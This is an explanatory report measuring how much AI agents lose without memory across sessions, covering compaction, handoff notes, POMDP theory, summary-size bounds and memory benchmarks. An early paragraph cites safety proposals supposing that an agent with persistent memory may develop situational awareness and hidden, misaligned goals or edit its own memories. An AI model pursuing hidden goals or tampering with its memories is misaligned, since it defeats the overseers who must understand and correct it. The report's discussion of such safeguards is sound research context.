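# The measured performance gap between AI agents with and without memory

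## What it means for an agent to have no memory

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and read large sets of documents, and a single job can run for hours. A session is one continuous run with a single context, which is the text available to the model as it works. By default, an agent carries nothing from one session to the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats this as the core difficulty of long-running agents. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, its engineers wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers can give an agent information from earlier sessions by storing notes, summaries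 or whole transcripts and feeding them back in. Experiments can measure how much worse an agent performs without this information and how much of the loss a short summary recovers.

A *memoryless agent* starts a session, or resumes a task, with no record of what it did before. *Episodic operation* means running an agent in separate sessions with nothing carried between them. The term can be confusing because "episodic memory" means nearly the opposite, a store of past events.

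Developers want to know how much performance an agent loses without memory, because memory takes work to build and tokens to run. Anthropic tells its customers that with memory each conversation with Claude improves the next, but the size of that improvement has to be measured. The loss also matters to people who propose deliberately keeping AI systems from carrying memories between episodes, since their systems would perform worse as a result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes, for safety, a system called Scientist AI that estimates the probabilities of answers to questions and has no goals of its own. Each query goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier calls. The paper argues that a persistent internal state yields situational awareness and may lead to hidden, misaligned goals, and that feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into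 the next query would turn it into an agent. Tkachenko (2024), in *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk*, proposes blocking an AI's access to its memory store or resetting the store regularly, in case the system is conscious and suffers. Tkachenko argues that past experience can affect an agent in the present only through memory, so a reset could reduce suffering from past memories and interrupt the continuous identity that suffers. Milder proposals keep memory but restrict it. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) calls for, among other things, memories that agents cannot edit, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for controls on what a system writes, retains, retrieves and deletes.

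### The agent loop

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change them. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, including both input and output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, which engineers call the *harness*, runs the tools and controls what enters the context. It first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call. The harness executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the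 model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. When the user replies, the harness appends the reply to everything so far and starts the loop again.

Codex sends the whole history with every request. OpenAI's interface has an option to refer back to an earlier response instead, but at the time of Bolin's post Codex did not use it, mainly so that each request would be self-contained and OpenAI would not have to store data for customers who forbid it. So even in the middle of a session, the model can access its previous step only through the transcript that the harness sends again, which is the source of the continuity a user notices.

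An agent's past can therefore affect its present behavior in only three ways. The first is through the context. The second is through *external state*, which is progress that stays in the environment, such as files, code or a database, whether or not the agent has any record of making it. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's primary output is often the code on the user's machine, not the closing message. The third is through a change to the weights, which takes further training. *Persistent memory* is information that the agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. Like external state, it sits outside the model, in a file or a database, and it has no effect until something loads it into the context.

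Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the loop into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the model π, with weights θ, picks an action *a* based on the current input *x*, the current goals *g* and whatever the reading function *R* retrieves from memory *M*. The updating function *U* then revises *M* using the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. A memoryless agent is one whose *M* is empty at the start of each session. Its earlier actions may still have changed the environment that *x* comes from. How much *x* reveals about that environment depends on the task, and the theory of partial observability deals with this question.

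An agent's history quickly outgrows its context window. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, describes a research agent that reads eight review articles on animals and other organisms used to study ageing. The articles take up about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 in total, and the agent's notes and reasoning add more. The agent has to drop some of this material from its context before it finishes the work. Even if it finishes, the next session starts without the findings unless the agent has saved them somewhere that outlasts the session.

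### One task, resumed in five ways

Suppose a coding agent is moving an online shop from one payment library to another, and the run stops after it has changed twenty of the forty files that need changing. By then the transcript contains three facts that the code does not show. The agent's first approach broke refunds, so the agent undid it. One test that fails now was already failing before the work began. The user also mentioned in passing that the subscriptions code should stay on the old library until next month. When work resumes, the harness supplies the original request again in every case.

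With the *full history*, the agent has every message, command and output in its context, including all three facts. The drawbacks are the cost of the tokens and the limit of the context window. A model also recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its context grows, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The model may therefore fail to use a fact that is in the transcript.

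*Compaction* replaces the accumulated history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model, so that the agent can keep working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise the message history, with attention to design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. It drops redundant tool output and continues from the summary and the five most recently accessed files. In the payment example, a decent summary would list the finished files and the trouble with refunds, but it might leave out the remark about subscriptions.

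Products differ considerably in how they do compaction. Codex used to write an ordinary text summary, but Bolin reports that it now receives an encrypted item in place of the old history, so an outsider cannot read what survived. He's guide also covers a lighter measure, tool-result clearing, which replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps the record of the call, so the agent can repeat it if it needs the data. Compaction does not have to destroy the original history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps a complete log outside the context window, from which the harness can fetch earlier events. (Anthropic calls this log the "session", a word this report uses differently.) An agent that can consult such a log is not limited to its summary, so a study of summaries needs to state whether its agents could do this.

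A *context reset* clears the context entirely and starts again. The previous agent may leave a *handoff note*, written at the end of its session for the next agent. Anthropic's post on harness design for long-running applications contrasts resets with compaction, which lets the same agent continue on a shortened history. After a reset, a fresh agent relies on the note to contain enough information to continue the work. Anthropic adopted resets because some models began to wrap up their work too early as they neared what they treated as their context limit, and compaction did not fix this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "same" agent and the "fresh" agent have identical weights and differ only in the text they read when work resumes.

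Without the note, the agent has only the original request and a repository in which twenty files already use the new library. It can list the files, run the tests and look at the version history. According to Anthropic's guide to context engineering, folder structure, file names and timestamps all give an agent useful signals, and here they would probably be enough to work out which files remain. But the failed approach to refunds left no trace, so the agent may try it again. It may also spend an hour on the test that never passed, and it will very likely convert the subscriptions code. Du illustrates the same problem with a debugging assistant that rediscovers the directory layout every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

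In the final case, the harness also restores the repository to its original condition, so the agent starts again with forty unconverted files, the same weights and the same request. This run differs from the first only because of randomness in how the model generates text. If the remaining budget covers twenty files, the agent cannot finish.

An agent with only the files and an agent with nothing are both memoryless, since neither has any record of what it did. Both have lost some knowledge about the work, but the agent with nothing has lost the work as well. How much this difference matters depends on the task. When a test suite shows exactly what remains to be done, an agent with only the files may perform nearly as well as one with the full history. When a user states a preference in one conversation and relies on it a week later, having the files doesn't help, because they never contained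 the preference. In practice, files can also preserve some memory, because a careful agent leaves comments and commit messages that partly serve as a handoff note. To a large extent, the experimenter determines the size of the loss in advance by choosing the task and what survives the reset.

### The memory gap and the share recovered

The *memory gap* is the score with full history or memory minus the score of the same agent with nothing carried over. The *share recovered* is the part of that gap which a summary or handoff note closes:

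$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score with summary} - \text{score with nothing}}{\text{score with full history} - \text{score with nothing}}$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with its full history, 50 with only a handoff note, and 20 with neither. The memory gap is 40 points. The note recovers 30 of those points, so the share recovered is 30/40, or 75%.

All three scores are necessary, but few studies ran all three conditions. An experiment with only the note and the empty condition would show a gain of 30 points, which is 75% of the gap if the agent scores 60 with full history but only 43% if it scores 90. An experiment with only the full history and the note would show a loss of 10 points, but not whether the note provided nearly all of the benefit of the full history or the agent would have scored almost as well with neither.

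The meaning of "nothing" matters just as much. The score of 20 might have come from runs in which the files were gone, while the agents with the note and the full history kept theirs. If an agent with the files but no note would have scored 45, then 25 points of the gap in the first calculation came from the files. The remaining gap is 15 points, and the note recovers 5 of them, or a third.

The share of the gap recovered is nearly useless when the gap is small. If an agent scores 60 with its full history, 58 with no history and 61 with the note, the note recovers 150% of the gap. On 100 tasks, a score of 60 has a standard error of about 5 points, so these differences could be chance. A share above 100% can also be real, because long contexts can lower performance.

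Even a study with all three conditions can mislead if the conditions differ in something besides memory. A common difference is the number of attempts. An agent that solves a task 40% of the time will solve it at least once in two independent attempts 64% of the time, even without memory. If only the agent with memory gets a second try, and a success on either try counts, 24 percentage points of the apparent benefit may come from the retry. A fair comparison would give the memoryless agent two tries as well.

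The conditions also differ in how many tokens they use. A full history makes every call longer, an agent uses tokens to reread files after a reset, and writing a summary uses tokens too. A limit on steps can therefore rank the same conditions differently from a limit on tokens. If a person or a stronger model writes the handoff note, it may contain insights that the agent with the full history never had, which will make preserving memory through a note look more effective than it is. A reset can cause the opposite error if it removes the task instructions along with the history, because the resulting drop in performance looks like an effect of losing memory.

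Du's survey groups together performance gaps that are not directly comparable. To support the claim that having memory often matters more than the choice of language model, Du cites simulated characters whose behaviour became repetitive without a reflection step, a Minecraft agent named Voyager that advanced more slowly without its library of stored skills, and an agent with active memory that completed more tasks than one with only a long context. The first is a description of behaviour, the second a speed and the third a completion rate, so they do not share a scale. The weaker agent in the third comparison was not memoryless either, since it had a long context to draw on. The survey also gives the Voyager figure, a factor of 15.3, two different meanings. In the text it is the speed lost by removing the skill library, but in a table it is Voyager's lead over earlier Minecraft agents, which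 may have differed from it in much besides memory.

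## What theory predicts for an agent that cannot remember

How much an agent loses by resuming a job with only the files depends on how much the files reveal. Control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers studied this problem long before language models could act as agents. They mostly considered robots and mazes, in settings much simpler than a code repository, where they could work out exactly when forgetting makes an agent perform worse.

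### Decision processes

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, and the agent chooses an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Noughts and crosses is an example if the opponent counts as part of the world, because what can happen next depends on the marks on the board, not the order in which the players made them.

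In symbols, the model has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The agent tries to maximise its return, the expected sum of its rewards *r*, with later rewards counting for less:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the state contains everything in the past that affects the future, so an agent that sees the state gains nothing by remembering how it got there. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maps each state to an action. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from this standard result.

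A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) follows the same rules as an ordinary one, but the agent doesn't see the state. Instead, it receives an observation *x* with probability *O*(*x* | *s*), and different states can produce the same observation. Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, describes an agent that leaves an office to reach a printer and ends up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but call for different actions. A fixed rule that maps each observation to one action must be wrong in one of those places, and an agent following any such rule takes an infinite number of steps on average to reach the printer.

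A "memoryless policy" in this literature bases each action only on the latest observation. A language-model agent after a reset is less restricted, because it remembers what it does within the new session and can look for information. For a coding agent, the fair equivalent of the observation is everything it can learn by reading the files and running the tests.

### Two rooms that look alike

Singh and colleagues use a world with two states, one observation and two actions. The states are like two identical rooms side by side, and the agent can go left or right. It earns 10 points for walking through the door into the other room. It loses 10 points for walking into an outer wall, which leaves it where it was. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in this example.

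An agent that could see which room it was in would earn 10 points at every step, for a return of 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. An agent without memory has only two fixed rules to choose from, always left and always right, because it sees the same observation in both rooms. If it starts in the left-hand room and always goes right, it earns 10 points once and then loses 10 at every later step by hitting the wall, so its return is 10 − 90 = −80. Tossing a coin at each step does better, since half of the moves succeed on average. An agent with a single bit of memory can record which way it went last and go the other way. If its first guess is wrong, it loses 10 points once and then succeeds at every step.

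| Policy | Return from the better starting room | Return from the worse starting room |
|---|---|---|
| Sees which room it is in | 100 | 100 |
| Always goes the same way | −80 | −100 |
| Tosses a coin (expected) | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers its last move (one bit) | 100 | 80 |

With stakes of *R* points in place of 10, the best fixed rule falls short of the agent that sees the room by 2γ*R*/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as *R* grows. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, and that even the best random policy can fall arbitrarily far short. This matters less for benchmarks, because the proof works by raising the stakes and a percentage score cannot drop by more than 100 points. The fixed rule still does badly on a percentage scale, however. If a return of −100 counts as 0% and a return of 100 as 100%, the fixed rule scores at most 10%,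 the coin 50% and the single bit at least 90%. The coin's score is relevant to language models because they usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent without memory may eventually leave a loop that a fixed rule would repeat forever.

Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard. Michael Littman proved in "Memoryless policies" (1994) that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling cite this result in *Learning Policies with External Memory* but add that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems.

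*Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) measured how well memoryless policies perform on problems that other researchers had published. In a maze that Littman had used, the agent sees only the eight squares around it, so some places look the same. The best memoryless policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 possible starting squares. An agent that always knows its position takes 404, only 3% fewer.

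A smaller maze by Parr and Russell gave the opposite result. The agent sees only whether it has a wall to its left or right, and it sometimes slips sideways. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 memoryless policies, and the best earned 0.024 points per step. In one group of squares that look alike, the move that is safe beside a penalty runs the agent into a wall in another square, where it stays until it happens to slip. When the agent could also use its previous observation, its score rose to 0.1124. A second past observation added nothing. Parr and Russell's method, which tracks the probability of being in each square, reached 0.12. If 0.12 is used as the full-history score, remembering one observation closes about 92% of the gap between no memory and full memory.

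A policy with memory can also do worse than one without. In a simulated office with unreliable sensors, Loch and Singh's memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 58.6% for the best of the earlier memory-based policies, which had more information but used it badly. Loch and Singh suspect that most well-designed engineering problems have good policies with little or no memory. Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, likewise object that the case against memoryless policies rests on specially constructed examples.

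An agent can keep its memory outside itself. Peshkin and colleagues consider a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is carrying anything, so halfway along it cannot tell which way to go. Letting the cart set, clear and observe one bit in its surroundings is enough to solve the task. With enough such bits, they argue, the best memoryless policy makes the whole system behave optimally. They compare the bits to a grocery list, and the comparison extends to an agent's files and handoff notes, provided the agent writes down the right information while it still has it.

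### When a summary loses nothing

An agent that knows the rules of its world can replace its whole history with a *belief state*, the probability of each possible state given everything it has done and observed:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

According to *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019), this summary is lossless in that an agent that acts on its belief can perform as well as one that acts optimally on the full record. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits belief states to Åström (1965) and gives a general condition for sufficiency. A summary *I* is sufficient if the agent can update it using only each new action and observation, and if it always gives the same probabilities for the current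 state as the complete record *I*ᶜ, so that *P*(*s* | *I*) = *P*(*s* | *I*ᶜ).

For belief states, the update is Bayes' rule. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents in essentially this form:

$$b'(s') = \eta\, O(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the probability that action *a* led to state *s′*. The factor *O* weights that probability by how well *s′* fits the new observation, and η rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the two-room example, the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to each room. After one move to the right it must be in the right-hand room, because it either came through the door or was already there and hit the wall. One bit is then enough to store the entire belief, even after a million moves.

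A summary for a particular job can be shorter still, because it can omit any distinction that does not affect future reward. The coding agent in the payment example could lose thousands of lines of test output without performing worse if its note listed the finished files and the three facts that the code does not show. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from this idea and examines what a given agent must carry forward to stay competent, rather than how far its history can shrink.

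An ideal agent would do at least as well with its full history as with a summary, since it could compute the summary itself. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that a language model, by contrast, will generally act differently on two histories that imply exactly the same belief, because it responds to wording and irrelevant detail. This sensitivity, like the length of the context, is a reason a good summary could beat the full history.

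### Why the writer of a summary cannot always know what to keep

These results guarantee that a lossless summary exists, but an agent can compute it only if it knows how its environment works. *PABU* (2026) points out that in practice agents know neither the environment's dynamics nor the ideal mapping from history to belief. The optimal policy for a POMDP may also be infinitely large, as Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) note, so they search for the best policy with a fixed amount of memory. A harness that caps the length of its summaries makes the same compromise.

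A more stubborn difficulty is that the future task may be unknown. A POMDP fixes its rewards in advance, so "whatever bears on future reward" has a definite meaning. A user who may ask anything tomorrow has fixed nothing. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem in one line. If compaction *C* discards anything, there are two different histories with the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2$$

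Suppose the refunds test failed with a timeout in one history and with a rounding error in another, and both summaries read "refunds test failed". If the user later asks which error it was, the model has the same text in both cases and can only guess. Longer summaries make identical summaries of different histories rarer, but they take up the space that compaction was supposed to free.

### How long a summary has to be

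*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a calculation by treating compaction as a game. The algorithm sees a set of items, such as error messages or design decisions, and must reduce them to a message within a fixed size limit. A question arrives afterward and must be answered from the message alone. In the *selection* version, the algorithm may only keep or drop whole items, as some tools do when they trim old messages. In the *generation* version, it may write anything that fits, as a model does when it writes a summary.

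Tirmazi and colleagues' main theorem connects the generation game to a much older problem, in which Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question that Alice hasn't seen, and Alice may send Bob one message. The length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with at most a given error rate is the problem's *one-way communication complexity*. The theorem states that this length equals the smallest workable compaction budget at the same error rate. The proof is short because the summariser is Alice and the model that later reads the summary is Bob. The theorem is useful because it lets decades of results about one-way communication apply to agents. It covers average error when the likely questions are known, and worst-case error when an adversary picks the question without seeing the summary. It does not cover an adversary who reads the summary before picking the question.

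They also show that generation can need far less space than selection. Suppose there are *n* possible items, each taking log₂ *n* bits to write down, and the memory must record exactly which ones the agent has seen. A generated message can use one bit per possible item to mark whether the agent has seen it, which takes *n* bits. Selection needs *n* log₂ *n* bits in the worst case, because an agent that has seen every item has to keep them all. With 1,024 possible items, selection needs up to 10,240 bits, while generation needs only 1,024.

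Even generation can save little space. In another of their examples, an agent scans a repository and records its dependencies, the outside packages the code uses. Later the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the code uses any of them. The user could name any package, so a summary that always gives the right answer has to determine the whole set of dependencies. By their formula, 1,000 dependencies with 64-bit identifiers need at least 54,000 bits, against 64,000 for the plain list. If the agent had received the list of flawed packages before compaction, it could have checked them and stored the answer in one bit.

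Simple questions take less memory to answer if some errors are acceptable. A Bloom filter is a compact data structure that records which items are in a set, but sometimes reports that an absent item is present. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would store the 1,000 dependencies in under 10,000 bits. But when a user checks 500 harmless packages against it, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

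Tirmazi and colleagues then tested Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context and told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given address was in the set. The service returned summaries of about 14,000 bits, less than two kilobytes, which described the collection in general terms. In three runs of 200 questions each, the model got 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% wrong, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it got 2% wrong. Even a Bloom filter of the same size as the summaries, which is a near-optimal encoding, would have got about a third of the questions wrong. The test covered one service and one model, on a task that suits prose summaries especially badly.

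The theory's lower bounds hold for every summariser, but an upper bound shows only that a short enough encoding exists, and a language model may be unable to write or read it. The theory also covers only a single compaction, which is the most favourable case because each new summary in a long session builds on the last and can only lose more information. The bounds assume that the agent has nothing but its summary, so they do not apply to an agent that can reread the repository's dependency file or search a stored log. An agent with a stored log could also wait for the question and then summarise the whole log, but Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that this would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per question for a history of 800,000 tokens on Claude Fable 5.

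### What experiments should find

When an agent can observe the current state of its environment, the memory gap should be close to zero. For a coding agent with a good test suite, a memory reset that leaves the files in place should add some steps but cause few failures. If an experiment finds a large gap on such a task, the likely causes are a tight step limit or an agent that doesn't check the current state.

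The gap should be large when a task depends on information found only in past interactions, such as a preference the user stated earlier. On these tasks, an agent without memory should score about as well as guessing allows. Guessing can score quite high when there are only two possible answers, so the gap should be larger on tests with open-ended answers than on tests with a few options.

How much a summary recovers should depend on how much of the past could matter and whether its writer could tell which parts would. When the hidden part of the state is small and obviously important, a few words should recover nearly everything, much as one remembered observation did in Parr and Russell's maze. Summaries should do worst when a later question could concern almost any detail, especially exact values and exceptions, which *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues summaries discard first.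 To test whether a summary was too short or its writer did not know what to keep, an experimenter can give the writer the later question in advance. If the score then rises to the full-history level, the summary was long enough and the writer only needed to know what to keep.

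## Tasks that need information from an earlier session

In theory, the gap between agents with and without memory should be largest on tasks that need information from an earlier session. Some benchmarks test recall of that information directly. For example, a user mentions in March that pollen gives her hay fever, then opens a new session in April and asks whether she has any allergies. Others use a long task in which each session depends on the results of earlier ones, which is closer to the work people want agents to do.

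### Recall tests

LoCoMo (Maharana and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used recall test. According to Du, a LoCoMo conversation has up to 35 sessions, more than 300 turns, and 9,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tester gives the conversation to a system and then asks questions about it. LongMemEval (Wu and colleagues, 2025) works the same way and has 500 questions. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory systems have nearly saturated both tests. However, a conversation of 16,000 tokens fits easily into a current model's context window, so a high score on LoCoMo does not show that a memory system could handle a history too long to reread.

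Later tests cover more kinds of memory. MemBench (2025) has separate questions for stated facts and for conclusions the agent must draw from them. MemoryAgentBench (2025) supplies the material piece by piece, as it would arrive in real use, and also tests whether the system can discard outdated information. Du reports that most systems fail conspicuously at this.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested all three conditions: no history, stored memory and full history. They took 50 fictional users from an existing dataset and selected 20 preferences for each, such as a pollen allergy. Each preference appears in three versions of the user's conversations. In the explicit version, the user states it outright. In the incidental version, the user reveals it while asking for something else, such as help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house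 instead of the park. In the inferential version, the user never names the allergy but describes watery eyes on windy days and asks for tablets that won't cause drowsiness. About three quarters of the conversation segments are unrelated to the 20 preferences. The full history is roughly 30,000 tokens per user.

The test question is the same in every version, for example "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" GPT-5 judges whether the answer is right. Four models were asked all 1,000 questions with no history, and each scored below 3%. Guessing "yes" could have been enough to get the allergy question right, so the models apparently declined to guess in most cases.

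The table shows the percentage of preferences each system recalled. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. BM25 is a search method that finds passages by matching words. Letta lets the model move records between its context and outside storage, Mem0 extracts short facts from each conversation, and Zep builds a graph of facts and when each was true.

| Condition | Explicit | Incidental | Inferential | Share recovered (explicit) |
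|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | under 3 | under 3 | under 3 | 0% |
| Zep | 52.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 62–63% |
| BM25 | 86.7 | 16.8 | 13.7 | 104% |
| Letta | 89.5 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 107% |
| Mem0 | 97.7 | 30.9 | 52.3 | 117% |
| Full history | 83.7 | 9.1 | 11.3 | 100% |

When the user had stated the preference outright, the memory gap was over 80 points. Three of these four memory systems recovered more than 100% of it, meaning that GPT-4o-mini answered better from a short extract than from the full history. This probably reflects the limits of GPT-4o-mini, a fairly old and small model, more than the benefits of memory. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled over 99% of the explicit preferences from the full history, which leaves a memory system almost no room to improve on them.

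The gap shrinks when the preference is harder to spot. From the full history, Gemini recalled 56.1% of the incidental preferences and Claude 49.0%, so the gap for these models was about 50 points. Mem0's score fell more steeply, from 97.7% to 30.9%. This fits the theory of summaries, because a system that extracts facts as it goes has to identify an allergy from an email about a tea house before anyone has asked about allergies.

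### The gap on LoCoMo

In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on LoCoMo by removing the memory from their own system, AI YOU, which creates "digital twins", chat agents that imitate their users. AI YOU keeps the latest 20 turns word for word, compresses older turns into summaries of events, and periodically draws general conclusions about the user from those summaries. The ablation used 300 LoCoMo questions and compared the model's performance when it received evidence retrieved from the conversation with its performance when it received only the question. The study did not include a full-history condition, so the share recovered cannot be calculated.

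| Model | With memory | Without memory | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.628 | 0.417 | 0.211 |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 0.641 | 0.429 | 0.212 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.563 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.296 | 0.193 | 0.103 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.318 | 0.216 | 0.102 |

The gap is far too large for chance on 300 questions, but the scores without memory are surprisingly high. Every model kept about two thirds of its score after losing all access to the conversation, whereas the models in Feng and colleagues' test fell below 3%. These scores include partial credit, but that doesn't explain why they are so high, since GPT-5.4 still got 38.4% of the answers fully right without the conversation. Lin and colleagues say that a model without the evidence relies on the wording of the question and on general expectations, and some LoCoMo answers may be easy to guess that way. The questions have also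 been public since 2024, so some could have been in a model's training data.

Two details make the exact size of the gap uncertain. GPT-5.4 produced valid output for 91.3% of the questions with memory and 100% without it, so formatting errors may have lowered its score with memory and made the gap look smaller. Qwen and DeepSeek had almost no formatting errors and show similar gaps. The OLMo models' scores with memory match their scores on a larger set of 1,542 questions to three decimal places, while the other models scored much higher on the 300 questions than on the larger set. The OLMo rows may therefore come from a different set of questions.

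Having a memory mattered much more than how it was designed. GPT-5.4 scored 0.625 without the general conclusions, 0.630 without the event summaries, and 0.629 with a plain prompt, which apparently came with the same retrieved passages. Lin and colleagues likewise conclude that retrieval accounts for most of the benefit.

Recall tests produce a large gap because they include only questions about the past. The score without memory mainly reflects how easy the questions are to guess, and the score with full history reflects how well the model reads. The difference is a poor estimate of how much an agent without memory would lose on ordinary work, where only some decisions depend on an earlier session. Recall tests are better suited to comparing memory systems, since the questions and the no-history score are the same for all of them.

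### Acting on a remembered preference

An agent can recall a fact when asked about it and still fail to use it when it matters. Feng and colleagues therefore paired each recall question with a request that doesn't mention the user's preference but should be answered with it in mind. For example, the user with the pollen allergy asks for a location and a packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 compares the agent's answer with one that the agent's underlying model wrote without memory, and the agent passes if its answer takes better account of the preference.

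GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it could recall with the full history in context, and on 54.6% with Mem0. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best performer, acted on about two thirds. All the systems were weakest on preferences about health and therapy, where ignoring the user could do the most harm.

Zep recalled 2.3% of the incidental preferences but passed 10.8% of the corresponding requests, so an agent that remembers almost nothing can apparently pass about one request in ten. Even so, across systems, a gap of 80 or 90 points on recall questions corresponds to a much smaller difference in what the agent does.

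### MemoryArena

He and colleagues built MemoryArena to measure memory through action. The benchmark has 701 tasks, each divided into an average of about seven subtasks. The agent completes each subtask in a separate session and carries forward only what its memory system provides. Later subtasks depend on earlier ones, unlike in benchmarks that run unrelated tasks in a row, where memory can help only by teaching general lessons. A whole task takes 57 actions on average. The tasks belong to four domains:

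- **Shopping (150 tasks).** The agent buys six products that must work together. For example, it buys a compact soundbar in one session and later needs a wall mount. The instructions for the mount say that compact soundbars go with articulating mounts and not with low-profile ones, but they do not say which soundbar the agent bought.
- **Group travel (270 tasks).** The first traveller already has a finished itinerary. Five to eight others join one at a time, and some of their requests refer to other people's plans. One traveller wants a breakfast priced within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day and with a higher rating.
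- **Web search (221 tasks).** The agent looks for a person, document or other target while the user adds one condition per session, for up to 16 sessions.
- **Formal reasoning (40 tasks in mathematics and 20 in physics).** Specialists split the main result of a research paper into a chain of lemmas. The agent answers a question about each, and some answers require results from earlier questions.

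He and colleagues compare three kinds of memory. A *long-context* agent receives the complete record of its earlier sessions before each new subtask, which is the full-history condition. A *memory agent* uses a separate system that determines what to store and in what form. The four memory agents are Letta, Mem0, a version of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph (Mem0-g), and ReasoningBank, which writes down general lessons from past attempts. A *retrieval system* stores past sessions in an index and fetches the passages that seem relevant. Examples are BM25 and an embedding search, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. MemoRAG and GraphRAG process the stored text further before searching it.

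The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.1-mini completed with each kind of memory. A shopping or travel task counts as completed only if the entire bundle or plan is right, while success in the other domains depends on the final subtask. The published average weights all five columns equally, and the last column weights them by their number of tasks.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Published average | Average weighted by tasks |
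|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1 | 0 | 6 | 26 | 45 | 16 | 5 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 45 | 15 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 19 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Mem0-g | 0 | 0 | 15 | 19 | 25 | 12 | 7 |
| ReasoningBank | 0 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 23 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 32 | 60 | 23 | 11 |
| MemoRAG | 0 | 0 | 22 | 23 | 50 | 19 | 10 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 55 | 17 | 4 |

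On the published average, memory agents score slightly lower than models given their full history, and retrieval systems score slightly higher. That ranking depends heavily on physics, which has only 20 tasks, so the embedding search's 15-point lead there amounts to three tasks. When every task counts equally, full history falls behind most of the alternatives, almost entirely because of web search. GPT-5.1-mini solved about 13 of the 221 web search tasks with its full history and about 62 with BM25, a difference too large to be chance.

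He and colleagues attribute the web search result to session length. Web search tasks average about 122,000 tokens, and they argue that early mistakes stay in the context and lead to later ones. Other experiments have found that long contexts degrade reasoning even when the content is correct. They also say that external memory gives consistent gains in formal reasoning, but their results support this only for some retrieval systems. All four memory agents did worse than full history in mathematics, and none did better in physics.

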